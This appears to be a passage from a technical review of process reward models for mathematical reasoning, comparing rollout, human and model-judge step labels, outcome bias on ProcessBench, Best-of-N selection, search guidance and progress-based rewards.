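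Errors in the human labels may explain part of the remaining disagreement. *VersaPRM* (2025), a paper on PRMs for several subjects, cites an estimate that PRM800K is around 80% accurate. It gives this figure alongside agreement rates for whole solutions, so the accuracy for individual steps could be higher. Even a perfect labelling method would not reach 100% agreement with PRM800K, so the accuracies in the table probably understate the quality of the rollout labels somewhat.

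### Why Math-Shepherd's labels looked better

Math-Shepherd reports a much more favourable result for its own labels. Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand and compared their annotations with hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 completer. With four rollouts per step, 86% of the labels matched the human annotations. A 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85%. Two older automatic methods, which compare each step with the steps of reference solutions, reached at most about 76%.

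The sample is small. If the steps are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error around 86% is about five percentage points. Even the bottom of that range is well above the results of Xie and colleagues, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The difficulty of the problems is a better explanation. When Wang and colleagues took a majority vote over 256 solutions from the same kind of 70B model, the answer was right for 88.0% of GSM8K test problems but only 39.4% of problems in a subset of MATH. A completer that can solve nearly every problem will rarely miss the right answer when it starts from a sound step. The completer in this check had a further advantage because its training data included the questions. Solutions that reach the right answer despite a hidden error are also rare on GSM8K, at least in ProcessBench. Under these conditions, a step's value is usually close to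 its correctness.

The same check is much weaker evidence about the rest of the Math-Shepherd data. Most of those solutions answer MATH problems, and Wang and colleagues labelled them with the much smaller Llemma-7B and eight rollouts per step instead of four. They acknowledge that the effect of label noise on the trained PRM was still undetermined and call for a fuller comparison between human and automatic labels.

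### Whether a better completer makes better labels

Wang and colleagues expected stronger completers to improve the labels further, and one later comparison supports this. *Athena* (2025), a paper on PRMs for problems with text and images, reports a test on 50 PRM800K questions with eight rollouts per step. The labels were 78.2% accurate with Mistral-7B as the completer and 83.4% accurate with Qwen2.5-72B. Both figures are higher than any in the study by Xie and colleagues, although both studies used human labels from the same dataset. The two samples may differ in difficulty or in the proportion of wrong steps, so only the comparisons within each study are informative.

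In the study by Xie and colleagues, model size made little difference to accuracy. The general 32B model was only about two points more accurate than the 7B one, and the two instruction-tuned mathematics models were equally accurate despite differing in size.

A stronger completer affects the labels in two opposing ways, which helps reconcile these results. It solves more problems from correct steps, which improves the labels, but it also recovers from more wrong steps, which makes the labels worse. Ding and colleagues conclude that a completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problems. A completer that is far too strong or far too weak for a problem tends to give every step the same label.

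For the four small completers they tested, labels were generally cleaner on problems that the completer usually solved, so failure to finish was the more serious of the two risks at that level of ability. A somewhat stronger completer would probably have helped on the harder problems. The balance between the risks could be different for a large reasoning model that routinely checks earlier work.

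Whether a completer tends to correct earlier mistakes may matter as much as its mathematical ability. The ideal completer for labelling would be good at mathematics but would continue from the given step without trying to correct it. The smallest mathematics model in the study by Xie and colleagues may be closer to this ideal than the general models are, which would explain why its labels changed so little when self-corrected successes were no longer counted.

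In *Athena*, keeping only the steps that the weak and strong completers labelled the same way raised accuracy to 94.1%. A label on which both models agree is less likely to reflect the limits of either. But the filter discards the disputed steps, which may include many of the difficult ones. It also cannot catch errors that have no effect on the answer, such as the wrong sign of x in a question about |x|, because both completers can reach the right answer despite them.

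## What a model trained on rollout labels learns

Rollout labels contain systematic errors that a PRM can learn. The labels tend to be positive for wrong steps that the completer can repair and negative for sound steps in problems that it cannot finish. If the errors were random, a PRM could average most of them out over hundreds of thousands of solutions and become more accurate than its labels. Because the errors are systematic, Ding and colleagues argue that a PRM trained on such labels only estimates the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from the current step.

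Most of the evidence on whether trained PRMs behave this way comes from Zhang and colleagues. Several of their results fit the description well, but some have other plausible explanations.

### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen mathematics model on four sets of labels and tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench. Two sets came from rollouts, one being the public Math-Shepherd data and the other the team's own 860,000 solutions. For the third, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, judge every step of the same 860,000 solutions, so that only the labels differed. The fourth was the human-labelled PRM800K.

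The first number in each table cell is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the PRM located the first error, and the second is the percentage of sound solutions it accepted.

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 | 40.1 |
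| Language model judge (same solutions) | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |

On the same 860,000 solutions, the judge's labels gave an average F1 of 46.5 and the rollout labels 40.1, but the rollout labels did better on easy problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels had the best F1 of the four (74.0, compared with 60.9 for the judge's labels and 68.2 for human labels). On the harder OlympiadBench, its F1 was 19.4, compared with 39.4 for the judge's labels. We would expect this pattern if the PRM had learned value, because a step's value is usually close to its correctness on easy problems but not on hard ones.

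The judge's labels are also imperfect. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a critic, it located the first error in only 38.7% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions, although it accepted 92.6% of the correct ones. The PRM trained on its labels also tends to miss errors. Missed errors in the labels make a PRM less sensitive to mistakes, but they do not teach it to reject correct steps just because the rest of the problem is hard.

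The comparison with human labels isolates the effect of the labels less well because PRM800K also contains different solutions, all written by one model and all for MATH problems. The PRM trained on PRM800K did best on the Olympiad-level sources, even though its smaller dataset and narrower range of problems should have been a disadvantage there. Better labels therefore probably explain at least part of its lead, though the choice of solutions may also have helped.

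Zhang and colleagues suggest that more data could still improve PRMs trained on rollout labels, since their 860,000 solutions gave a better result than Math-Shepherd's 440,000. But different models wrote the solutions and rollouts in the two datasets. An earlier experiment in the same paper also makes the suggestion doubtful. The team generated at least 3 million solutions for it, six to eight for each of about 500,000 problems, and the average F1 was 40.2.

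The average barely moved because gains on easy problems offset losses on hard ones. With the larger dataset and hard labels, the PRM located more errors on GSM8K (67.1%, up from 62.3%), but it accepted fewer sound solutions on OlympiadBench (28.0%, down from 41.3%) and Omni-MATH (41.9%, down from 54.4%). The extra data may have made the PRM better at predicting its labels, including the negative labels on sound steps in hard problems. However, the larger dataset also included solutions from newer models, so its size may not be the cause.

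### Two ways to fail on hard problems

The two PRMs trained on rollout labels fail on OlympiadBench in opposite ways. The one trained on the Qwen team's data rejects 58.7% of the sound solutions. The one trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepts nearly all of them but locates only 7.4% of the errors. A score that follows value could produce either result, but this is a conjecture that the experiments do not test directly.

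Such a score could lead a PRM to reject sound solutions. With hard labels and eight rollouts, the ideal score for a step is 1 − (1 − V)⁸, where V is the completer's chance of success from that step. This score falls below 0.5 when V is less than about 8%, so a PRM with a threshold of 0.5 should reject any step below that value, even if the step is sound.

Steps like this are common in hard problems. Given eight attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, from the same series as the completers, found the right answer at least once for 98.1% of GSM8K problems, 92.0% of MATH problems and 59.6% of OlympiadBench problems. On the remaining 40% or so of OlympiadBench, even a correct first step would often be labelled wrong. A PRM that has learned to recognise such problems would give low scores to sound steps in them.

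The share of sound solutions that the PRM rejects rises in the same order, from 8.8% on GSM8K to 28.1% on MATH and 58.7% on OlympiadBench. These rates are higher than the shares of unsolved problems, perhaps because a single low step score is enough to reject a solution. The PRM also locates fewer errors because of false alarms on early steps, since a prediction counts only if it matches the error's exact position.

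A PRM could accept almost everything if its training labels were mostly positive. The Math-Shepherd data covers only GSM8K and MATH. If its completer had already learned the training questions, as Wang and colleagues recommend, many wrong steps would have received positive labels. The PRM would then learn to give high scores by default, and might keep doing so on Olympiad problems unlike any in its training data.

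The choice of starting model probably matters as well as the labels. The PRM released by Math-Shepherd's developers uses the same labelling method but started from a different language model. On OlympiadBench, it accepts 71.1% of sound solutions and locates 15.0% of errors.

One result fits the conjecture less well. A PRM trained on soft labels should learn V itself, so at a threshold of 0.5 it should reject every sound step with a value below 50%, including many that a PRM trained on hard labels accepts. But when Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds on their larger dataset, the two behaved almost identically. On OlympiadBench, both located 13.2% of the errors, and the soft-label PRM accepted 29.2% of the sound solutions, compared with 28.0% for the hard-label PRM.

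The similarity makes sense if the completers nearly always succeed on some problems and nearly always fail on others, because soft and hard labels are then mostly the same. A lower threshold for the soft-label PRM would also explain it. If neither is true, at least one of these PRMs gives scores that are not close to the values it should have learned.

### Errors that leave the final answer right

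Solutions that contain an error but end in the right answer offer a more direct test. A PRM that judges step correctness should find these errors about as often as other errors of similar difficulty, while one that predicts value should miss more of them because the solutions still reached the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues report that, for the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, the Qwen model fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of cases on average, while the same model fine-tuned on PRM800K located it in 38.2%.

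These averages weight the four sources equally, so the 7 GSM8K solutions together count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. One more success on GSM8K would raise the average by 3.6 points. If all 521 solutions count equally, the reported percentages correspond to about 19 successes (3.6%) with Math-Shepherd's labels and 174 (33.4%) with human labels. The gap remains large, but the scores of some other PRMs change more. The larger Skywork PRM falls from 27.8% to 16.5%, because finding the error in four of the seven GSM8K solutions had raised its average.

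The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels misses most errors of every kind, so a low success rate alone does not show outcome bias. A better test is whether the PRM locates a smaller percentage of errors when the final answer is right. The published figures allow this comparison, because the number of successes on wrong-answer solutions is the number on all flawed solutions minus the number on flawed solutions with right answers. The table shows the percentage of errors that each PRM located.

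| Source | Math-Shepherd labels, right answer | Math-Shepherd labels, wrong answer | Human labels, right answer | Human labels, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 48.0 | 42.9 | 53.5 |
| MATH | 9.6 | 20.6 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 4.3 | 8.4 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 1.2 | 5.4 | 28.2 | 30.6 |

The PRM trained on human labels locates errors about as often when the final answer is right as when it is wrong. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels is about twice as likely to locate an error when the answer is wrong on MATH and OlympiadBench, and more than four times as likely on Omni-MATH. This is strong evidence of outcome bias in the second PRM, because if errors that leave the answer correct were just subtler, the PRM trained on human labels should also have had much more trouble with them.

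The gap between right-answer and wrong-answer solutions is smaller for other PRMs trained on rollout labels. For Math-Shepherd's original PRM, the same calculation on MATH gives 12.8% when the final answer is right and 19.0% when it is wrong. The corresponding figures are 13.7% and 15.4% on OlympiadBench, and 14.7% and 14.0% on Omni-MATH. Two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, which follow Math-Shepherd's training method, also show almost no gap on these two Olympiad-level sources.

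On the Olympiad-level sources, chance may hide a gap between how well the RLHFlow PRMs locate errors in solutions with right final answers and in those with wrong ones. These PRMs reject about half of the sound solutions, so they probably flag many correct steps in flawed solutions too. Zheng and colleagues found that errors tend to occur early in a solution, so a PRM that often flags early steps will sometimes flag the erroneous one by luck. This should happen about as often whether the final answer is right or wrong.

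Human labels do not solve the problem either, since the PRM trained on PRM800K failed to locate the error in two-thirds of the 521 solutions. The two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on solutions where the rollout labels and the judge agreed did better, locating the error in 55.7% and 65.6% of the pooled cases.

### Which step's score should rank a solution

To choose among several complete solutions, a developer has to turn each solution's step scores into a single number. Common choices are the product of the scores, the lowest score and the score of the last step. The best choice depends on what the scores mean.

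If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. A simpler alternative is to score the solution by its lowest step score.

Values work differently. If the completer itself writes the next step, the value after that step is on average equal to the value before it:

V(current steps) = average of V(current steps + next step)

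Each step's value is a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct, made with more information than the forecast before it. By the last step the solution has stated its answer, so the true value is 1 or 0 and the earlier forecasts add no information. Multiplying the step values counts the problem's difficulty several times and penalises longer solutions.

Suppose a PRM gives solution A the scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and solution B the scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, B is better, because its scores multiply to 0.144 and A's to 0.108. If each score is a value, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, A is better, because it has probably reached the right answer despite an unpromising start.

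Zhang and colleagues tested this by using PRMs to choose among eight solutions per problem. They report that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product of the step scores or the lowest step score worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Their detailed results are less consistent. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

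| PRM | Labels | Last score | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd's original PRM | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow (Mistral data) | Rollouts | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow (DeepSeek data) | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
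| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge in agreement | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The last score is the best choice for just one of the four PRMs trained only on rollout labels. It is also the best choice for both Skywork PRMs, whose label source is unclear. Most differences are around one point or less.

The result also depends on which model wrote the solutions. On solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data scored 69.3 with the last score, 69.5 with the product and 69.4 with the lowest score. The last score did badly on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU STEM. Without that benchmark, the last score leads the product by 68.4 to 67.8, but this is weak evidence because the exclusion was chosen after seeing the results. On three Chinese benchmarks with the same 72B solver, the last score was best for this PRM, but it was also best for the one trained on PRM800K.

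Even a clear advantage for the last score would not prove that a PRM predicts value. Uesato and colleagues' human label for the last step covers the whole solution, so the last score should work well for their PRM too. But many solutions in PRM800K stop at the first error, so it contains few final steps that follow an earlier mistake. This could make the last score of a PRM trained on it less reliable for reasons unrelated to value.

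### Where the lowest score falls

When a developer ranks solutions by the product of their step scores or by the lowest one, the lowest-scoring step has the most influence. Zhang and colleagues checked where this step occurred in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For four open PRMs (both versions of EurusPRM, Math-Shepherd's original PRM and the larger Skywork PRM), the lowest-scoring step was the final one in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for the two PRMs they released.

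The final step usually contains the answer. If the lowest score fell on a step at random, it would fall on the final step in about 20% of five-step solutions and 11% of nine-step solutions, and solutions in ProcessBench average roughly five to nine steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have shifted towards judging answers, which they attribute to optimising PRMs for Best-of-N.

The results do not isolate Best-of-N tuning as the cause of the drift. The two EurusPRMs are implicit PRMs, which derive their step scores from an ORM trained on labels for whole responses, so they were outcome-based before any such tuning. Math-Shepherd's original PRM is the only one of the four known to have learned from rollout labels. Testing whether tuning causes the drift would require comparing the same PRM before and after it.

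A low score on the final step may also be justified. If a solution ends in a wrong answer, its final step contains a false statement, and a PRM may assign that step a higher probability of error than the earlier step where the mistake began. An accurate value model would also score the final step lowest, because no chance of a right answer remains.

Even with majority voting over eight solutions, the same solver answered only 66.2% of problems correctly on average across the seven benchmarks, so probably more than a third of its individual solutions end in a wrong answer. An accurate value model might therefore give the final step the lowest score in close to 40% of solutions.

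A PRM that often gives its lowest score to the final step may be predicting value, but it may also be justifiably giving low scores to wrong answers. Counting only solutions with right answers would be more informative. In those solutions, an accurate value model would give the final step its highest score, and an accurate judge of steps would have no reason to score it lowest if the reasoning is sound. If the final step still often received the lowest score, that would suggest that the PRM assigns low confidence to the answer.

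### An outcome reward model as an error finder

If PRMs trained on rollout labels behave like ORMs, an ORM should find errors about as well as they do. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM that normally gives one score to a complete response. They truncated each ProcessBench solution after each step and had the ORM score every partial solution.

The ORM's average F1 was 38.9, close to the 40.1 of the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels and higher than that of several open PRMs. But the ORM has 72 billion parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the PRMs, so its size may have made up for less suitable training.

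On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the ORM scored 37.6 and 27.4, better than any of the PRMs trained only on rollout labels. On GSM8K, it scored only 43.5 and accepted just 46.1% of the sound solutions, compared with 91.2% for the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels. It may have rejected so many because it learned from complete responses and gives low scores to partial solutions, which have no answer yet. A similar average does not show that the ORM and the PRMs judge steps in the same way.

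*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of training the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. ImplicitPRM and AutoPSV, which derive step scores from labels for whole solutions, reached average F1 scores of 41.5 and 45.3 with 197,000 solutions. Ding and colleagues' SCAN, which uses rollout labels, reached 61.7.

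Part of SCAN's lead may come from removing some of the noise in its labels. Still, the gap of at least 16 points suggests that rollout labels contain information about individual steps that a single label for the whole solution does not easily provide. A PRM trained on these labels can have outcome bias and still be much better than an ORM at finding errors.

### When an outcome-trained model learns to check steps

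The main evidence against a sharp contrast between outcome and process training comes from Uesato and colleagues. They trained their ORM on outcome labels, which are in effect rollout labels with K = 1, because the rest of the solution serves as the only rollout. If outcome labels always led to strong outcome bias, this ORM should have shown it.

Uesato and colleagues tested a reward model trained on outcome labels on 162 solutions with 913 steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the model to learn than working out the final answer internally and comparing it with the solution's.

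Part of the difference may arise because the ORM scores steps without access to later ones. Suppose a solution has two sound steps and then a mistake that leads to a wrong answer. The outcome label for the sound steps is "wrong". When the ORM scores those steps, its input doesn't include the later mistake, so it will probably give them a high score. That score agrees with the human labels and disagrees with the outcome labels, but it does not show that the ORM checked the steps.

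The last step is a better test because the model has nothing left to predict. The human and outcome labels differ there only if the answer is right but the reasoning contains an error. The ORM still agreed more closely with the human labels, so it must have given low scores to some of those solutions. But such solutions are rare on GSM8K, so this result probably comes from a small number of cases.

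Their reranking results also suggest that the ORM's scores reflect whether the reasoning is sound. Among selected solutions with right answers, 11.4% contained a reasoning error with majority voting and 4.4% with ORM reranking. A model that scored only the answer would not have favoured the sound solutions, since the flawed ones also had right answers. The estimates are rough, with rates ranging from 4.8% to 18.0% for majority voting and from 0.6% to 8.3% for the ORM, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find an error.

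Uesato and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on how rarely incorrect steps lead to right answers in these problems. In ProcessBench, that frequency changes quickly as problems get harder. The middle column of the table gives the share of flawed solutions that have a right answer. The last column gives the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the outcome once we know whether the solution contains an error. Without that knowledge, the uncertainty is exactly one bit, because half of the solutions from each source have a right answer.

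| Source | Flawed solutions with a right answer | Remaining uncertainty about the outcome (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.4% | 0.11 |
| MATH | 15.8% | 0.37 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.4% | 0.53 |
| Omni-MATH | 34.1% | 0.70 |

On GSM8K, knowing whether a solution is sound is almost enough to tell whether its answer is right, so a model can learn to predict outcomes by learning to check steps. On Omni-MATH, checking the steps perfectly would still leave 0.70 of the original one bit of uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Other clues, such as how difficult the problem looks or whether the answer seems plausible, can therefore improve the predictions of a model trained on outcomes more there than on GSM8K.

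Fan and colleagues formalise this idea for a model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. They train the model to check a solution, label each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same input and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If careful checking leads to better predictions, training should reinforce it too.

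They derive a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the correctness of the steps:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error rate) − H(D | Y, R)

D is whether the final answer is right, Y is the set of true step labels, and R is what the model has worked out before it starts to write. H measures uncertainty in bits. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to guess without reasoning, the final predictions are accurate, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome.

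The ProcessBench figures allow a rough estimate of the bound. If the model cannot guess the outcome at all before it reasons, the first term is one bit. If it then predicts the outcome wrongly 5% of the time, the second term is 0.29 bits. With the remaining uncertainty for GSM8K as the third term, the bound is about 0.60 bits. For Omni-MATH, it is only about 0.01 bits, so accurate outcome predictions would guarantee almost nothing about the steps.

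The trained models made many good step judgements, which is consistent with a low bound. By training on only 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome, Fan and colleagues raised the average F1 of one 4B Qwen3 model from 63.8 to 77.7 and that of another from 60.3 to 85.2. On Omni-MATH, the two reached 69.0 and 80.0. Both models could find many errors before this training, so the outcome reward seems to have strengthened an existing ability rather than created it.

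In the same study, the versions that scored steps without written reasoning reached only 26.7 and 28.6, although they started from the same base model as the one that reached 77.7 and had the same number and kind of outcome labels. Outcome supervision can therefore produce a poor error finder or a good one, and much of the difference appears to come from the model's ability to work through the steps before judging them.

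## Where predicting the final answer is useful

Outcome bias is a fault in a PRM that has to find errors, but developers mostly use PRMs to pick one of several answers, guide a search for a solution, or reward a model during training. In each case they want a correct final answer, so value is a natural thing to measure. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step scores should help a model reach correct answers, not assess its mathematics, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer.

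### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-N is graded only on the final answer, so the ideal score for a finished solution is the probability that its answer is right. The correctness of the steps matters only as evidence about the answer. Suppose a model writes two solutions to a hard problem. Solution A contains an invalid deduction but reaches the right answer, while solution B contains a mistake and reaches a wrong one. A scorer that accurately rates steps gives both a low score and could pick either, whereas one that accurately predicts answers picks A. The answer predictor loses this advantage if the model also writes a fully correct solution, because the step scorer will then pick that one.

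Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources fits this reasoning. They used each PRM to choose among eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The PRM trained on their rollout labels chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time on average, compared with 65.3% for the PRM trained on a language model judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. The ranking was reversed on ProcessBench.

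| Selection method | Minerva Math | Average of the other six benchmarks | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, rollout labels (Qwen team's data) | 41.9 | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| PRM, language model judge's labels | 39.0 | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| PRM, human labels | 37.1 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| PRM, rollout labels (Math-Shepherd data) | 36.8 | 68.9 | 64.3 |
| Majority voting | 41.2 | 70.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (rollouts and judge in agreement) | 42.6 | 71.7 | 67.6 |

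These gaps are too small to support strong conclusions. More than two-thirds of the rollout labels' lead over human labels comes from Minerva Math, and on the other six benchmarks the two PRMs are less than half a point apart. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which also come from rollouts, did worse than the one trained on human labels. All four PRMs scored below majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers and needs no reward model.

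Best-of-N is a poor measure of how well a reward model finds errors. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter ORM and PRM chose a right answer at nearly the same rate in Best-of-N, 68.9% and 69.3%, but their F1 scores for finding errors on ProcessBench were 38.9 and 78.3.

Best-of-N can therefore hide outcome bias. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a PRM gets full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps. If the PRM gets better at detecting those flaws, its Best-of-N score may stay the same or even fall. A developer who keeps the training run with the highest score may thus unintentionally select for answer prediction. Still, a PRM can do well at both Best-of-N and finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks and finds errors much better than the PRMs trained only on rollout labels.

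For strong reasoning models, choosing a solution with a PRM seems to add little to majority voting. Feng and colleagues sampled up to 64 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on three sets of competition problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and CNMO 2024. They ranked each solution by its lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Across the two models, three sets and four sample sizes, the PRM did better than majority voting in two of 24 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in 17. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so most of the differences amount to a single problem.

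Better selection could have helped, because at least one of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions per problem was right for 93.3% of the AIME 2025 problems, while majority voting answered 76.7% correctly. Outcome bias is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because this PRM was trained only on solutions where the rollout labels and a language model judge agreed. Those solutions came from ordinary Qwen mathematics models, so the PRM may not transfer well to the output of reasoning models.

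When DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B judged their own solutions instead, they solved at most two more problems than majority voting on any set. Their judgements were unreliable on the hardest problems. On one CNMO problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, of which only two were right.

### Guiding a search

In a search, the PRM scores partial solutions, and the best one to extend is the one most likely to lead to the right answer. Beam search, a common method, samples several possible next steps for each partial solution, keeps the few extended solutions with the highest scores, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

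Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that outcome labels are enough to train a model for this purpose. Their outcome-supervised value model (OVM) learns from the same kind of labels as Uesato and colleagues' ORM, which mark every step of a solution by whether the final answer is right. If ten training solutions begin with the same step and six reach the right answer, the score with the lowest squared error for that step is the success rate, 0.6. An OVM can therefore learn to estimate value without separate rollouts from each step. But most longer partial solutions occur only once in the training data, so the model has to generalise from similar examples to score them.

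On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues compared beam search guided by an OVM with an ORM that chose among finished solutions. With Llama2-7B and 20 samples per problem, beam search reached 69.0% accuracy and the ORM reached 65.5%. With 100 samples, they reached 73.8% and 71.9%. Mistral-7B, a stronger model, reached 84.7% with either method at 100 samples.

The benefit was larger in Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 20 samples, the search solved 78.7% of the puzzles and the ORM solved 65.3%. This puzzle also shows why correct steps are not enough in a search. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, a player could start with 6 − 4 = 2. The arithmetic is correct, but the remaining numbers (1, 1 and 2) cannot make 24. Starting with 4 × 6 = 24 leaves two ones, and multiplying by them solves the puzzle. A PRM that judges only correctness gives the search no basis for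 choosing the second opening over the first.

Yu and colleagues trained one PRM on labels for whether each step was correct and another on labels that also required the step to help reach the answer. The two sets of labels matched in 98.6% of cases in GSM8K but only 56.9% in Game of 24. In Game of 24, the PRM trained on correctness alone failed to guide the search, while the OVM and the PRM trained on the combined labels succeeded.

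On GSM8K, the choice mattered less. When the search used 20 samples, 65.8% of the solutions left at the end had the right answer with the OVM, 65.9% with the correctness labels and 67.4% with the combined labels. Correctness therefore still seems to add some information, perhaps because step labels are easier to learn from when training data is limited.

Value can also be used to choose where a search should backtrack. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li and colleagues train a PRM to predict both the value of a partial solution and how reliable that prediction is. Their search generates solutions in batches and stops once the best one is clearly ahead. Otherwise, it takes another promising solution, finds the first step with a low score and tries again from just before that step. On problems that combine text and images, this used up to 33.6% fewer tokens than generating 16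 solutions for every problem, with higher accuracy. Backtracking can help even when the low-scoring step is correct, because the model may be unable to build on it.

These uses depend on which model's success rate the PRM has learned to predict. A strong completer may often reach the right answer from a partial solution that the weaker model doing the actual work can rarely finish correctly. Even a perfect value model can lead a search through a false step to a right answer, which matters if anyone intends to rely on the reasoning.

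### Value in general reward models

The argument for value also applies outside mathematics. Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses labelled by human preference. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that this training normally uses only the score at the end of each response, so the scores at earlier positions are mostly noise. He proposes training each earlier score to predict the final one.

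Temporally coherent reward modelling adds two penalties to the training loss. One is the squared difference between each earlier score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between neighbouring scores. With ideal training, the score at each position becomes the expected final score given the text so far.

After this extra training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score halfway through a response identified the better of two responses 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% after ordinary training. Accuracy at the end of the response was almost unchanged. The paper's title is therefore somewhat misleading, because a reward model becomes a good value function only after the extra training.

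On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in this way on mathematics solutions with outcome labels reached an average F1 of 44.9. ImplicitPRM, which also needs only outcome labels, reached 43.2 with the same model size. Both scored far below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a much larger model trained on step labels. Nikulkov cautions that the expected final score does not measure the quality of the text so far.

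In reinforcement learning, however, developers often need the expected final score. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, normally requires one model to score finished responses and another to estimate the expected final score of partial ones. Nikulkov used a single model for both, which reduced peak memory use by 27% and time per training step by 19% without making the trained language model worse.

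### Rewarding progress

Value has a drawback as a reward for individual steps, because it also gives a step credit for everything that came before it. A poor step in a promising solution can have a higher value than a good step in an unpromising one. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress, which is the change in value across a step:

progress = V_μ(solution after the step) − V_μ(solution before the step)

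Here μ is the prover, a completer that can be a different model from the one in training. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a PRM trained to predict this difference. Setlur and colleagues add its prediction to the value for the model in training, π:

step reward = V_π(solution after the step) + α × progress

The constant α sets the weight of progress. Suppose that both models have the same values, and that the next step lowers the value of partial solution A from 0.60 to 0.55 and raises the value of partial solution B from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that ranks by value puts A first, even though A's latest step made success less likely. The progress is −0.05 for A and +0.20 for B, so with α = 1 the combined scores are 0.50 and 0.70, and the search puts B first.

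How much the progress term helps depends heavily on the choice of prover. If the prover is the same as the model in training, the term adds nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. A very strong prover adds little, because it can reach the answer from almost any step and its chance of success barely changes between steps.

Setlur and colleagues mostly used a Best-of-K prover, which makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. Its value is 1 − (1 − V)^K, where V is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The same formula gives the chance that a step gets a positive hard label from K rollouts. Suppose a step raises V from 0.10 to 0.20. With K = 4, the prover's value rises from 0.34 to 0.59, which is progress of about 0.25. With K = 32, it rises from 0.97 to almost 1, which is progress of only 0.03. In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model,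 K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. The best prover for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had 9 billion parameters, so a prover can be weaker than the model it helps.

Setlur and colleagues report that, on MATH, beam search with PAVs was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. They also report an eightfold gain in efficiency over beam search guided by value alone. In reinforcement learning, they found that PAVs improved accuracy by more than 6% over training on outcome rewards and needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

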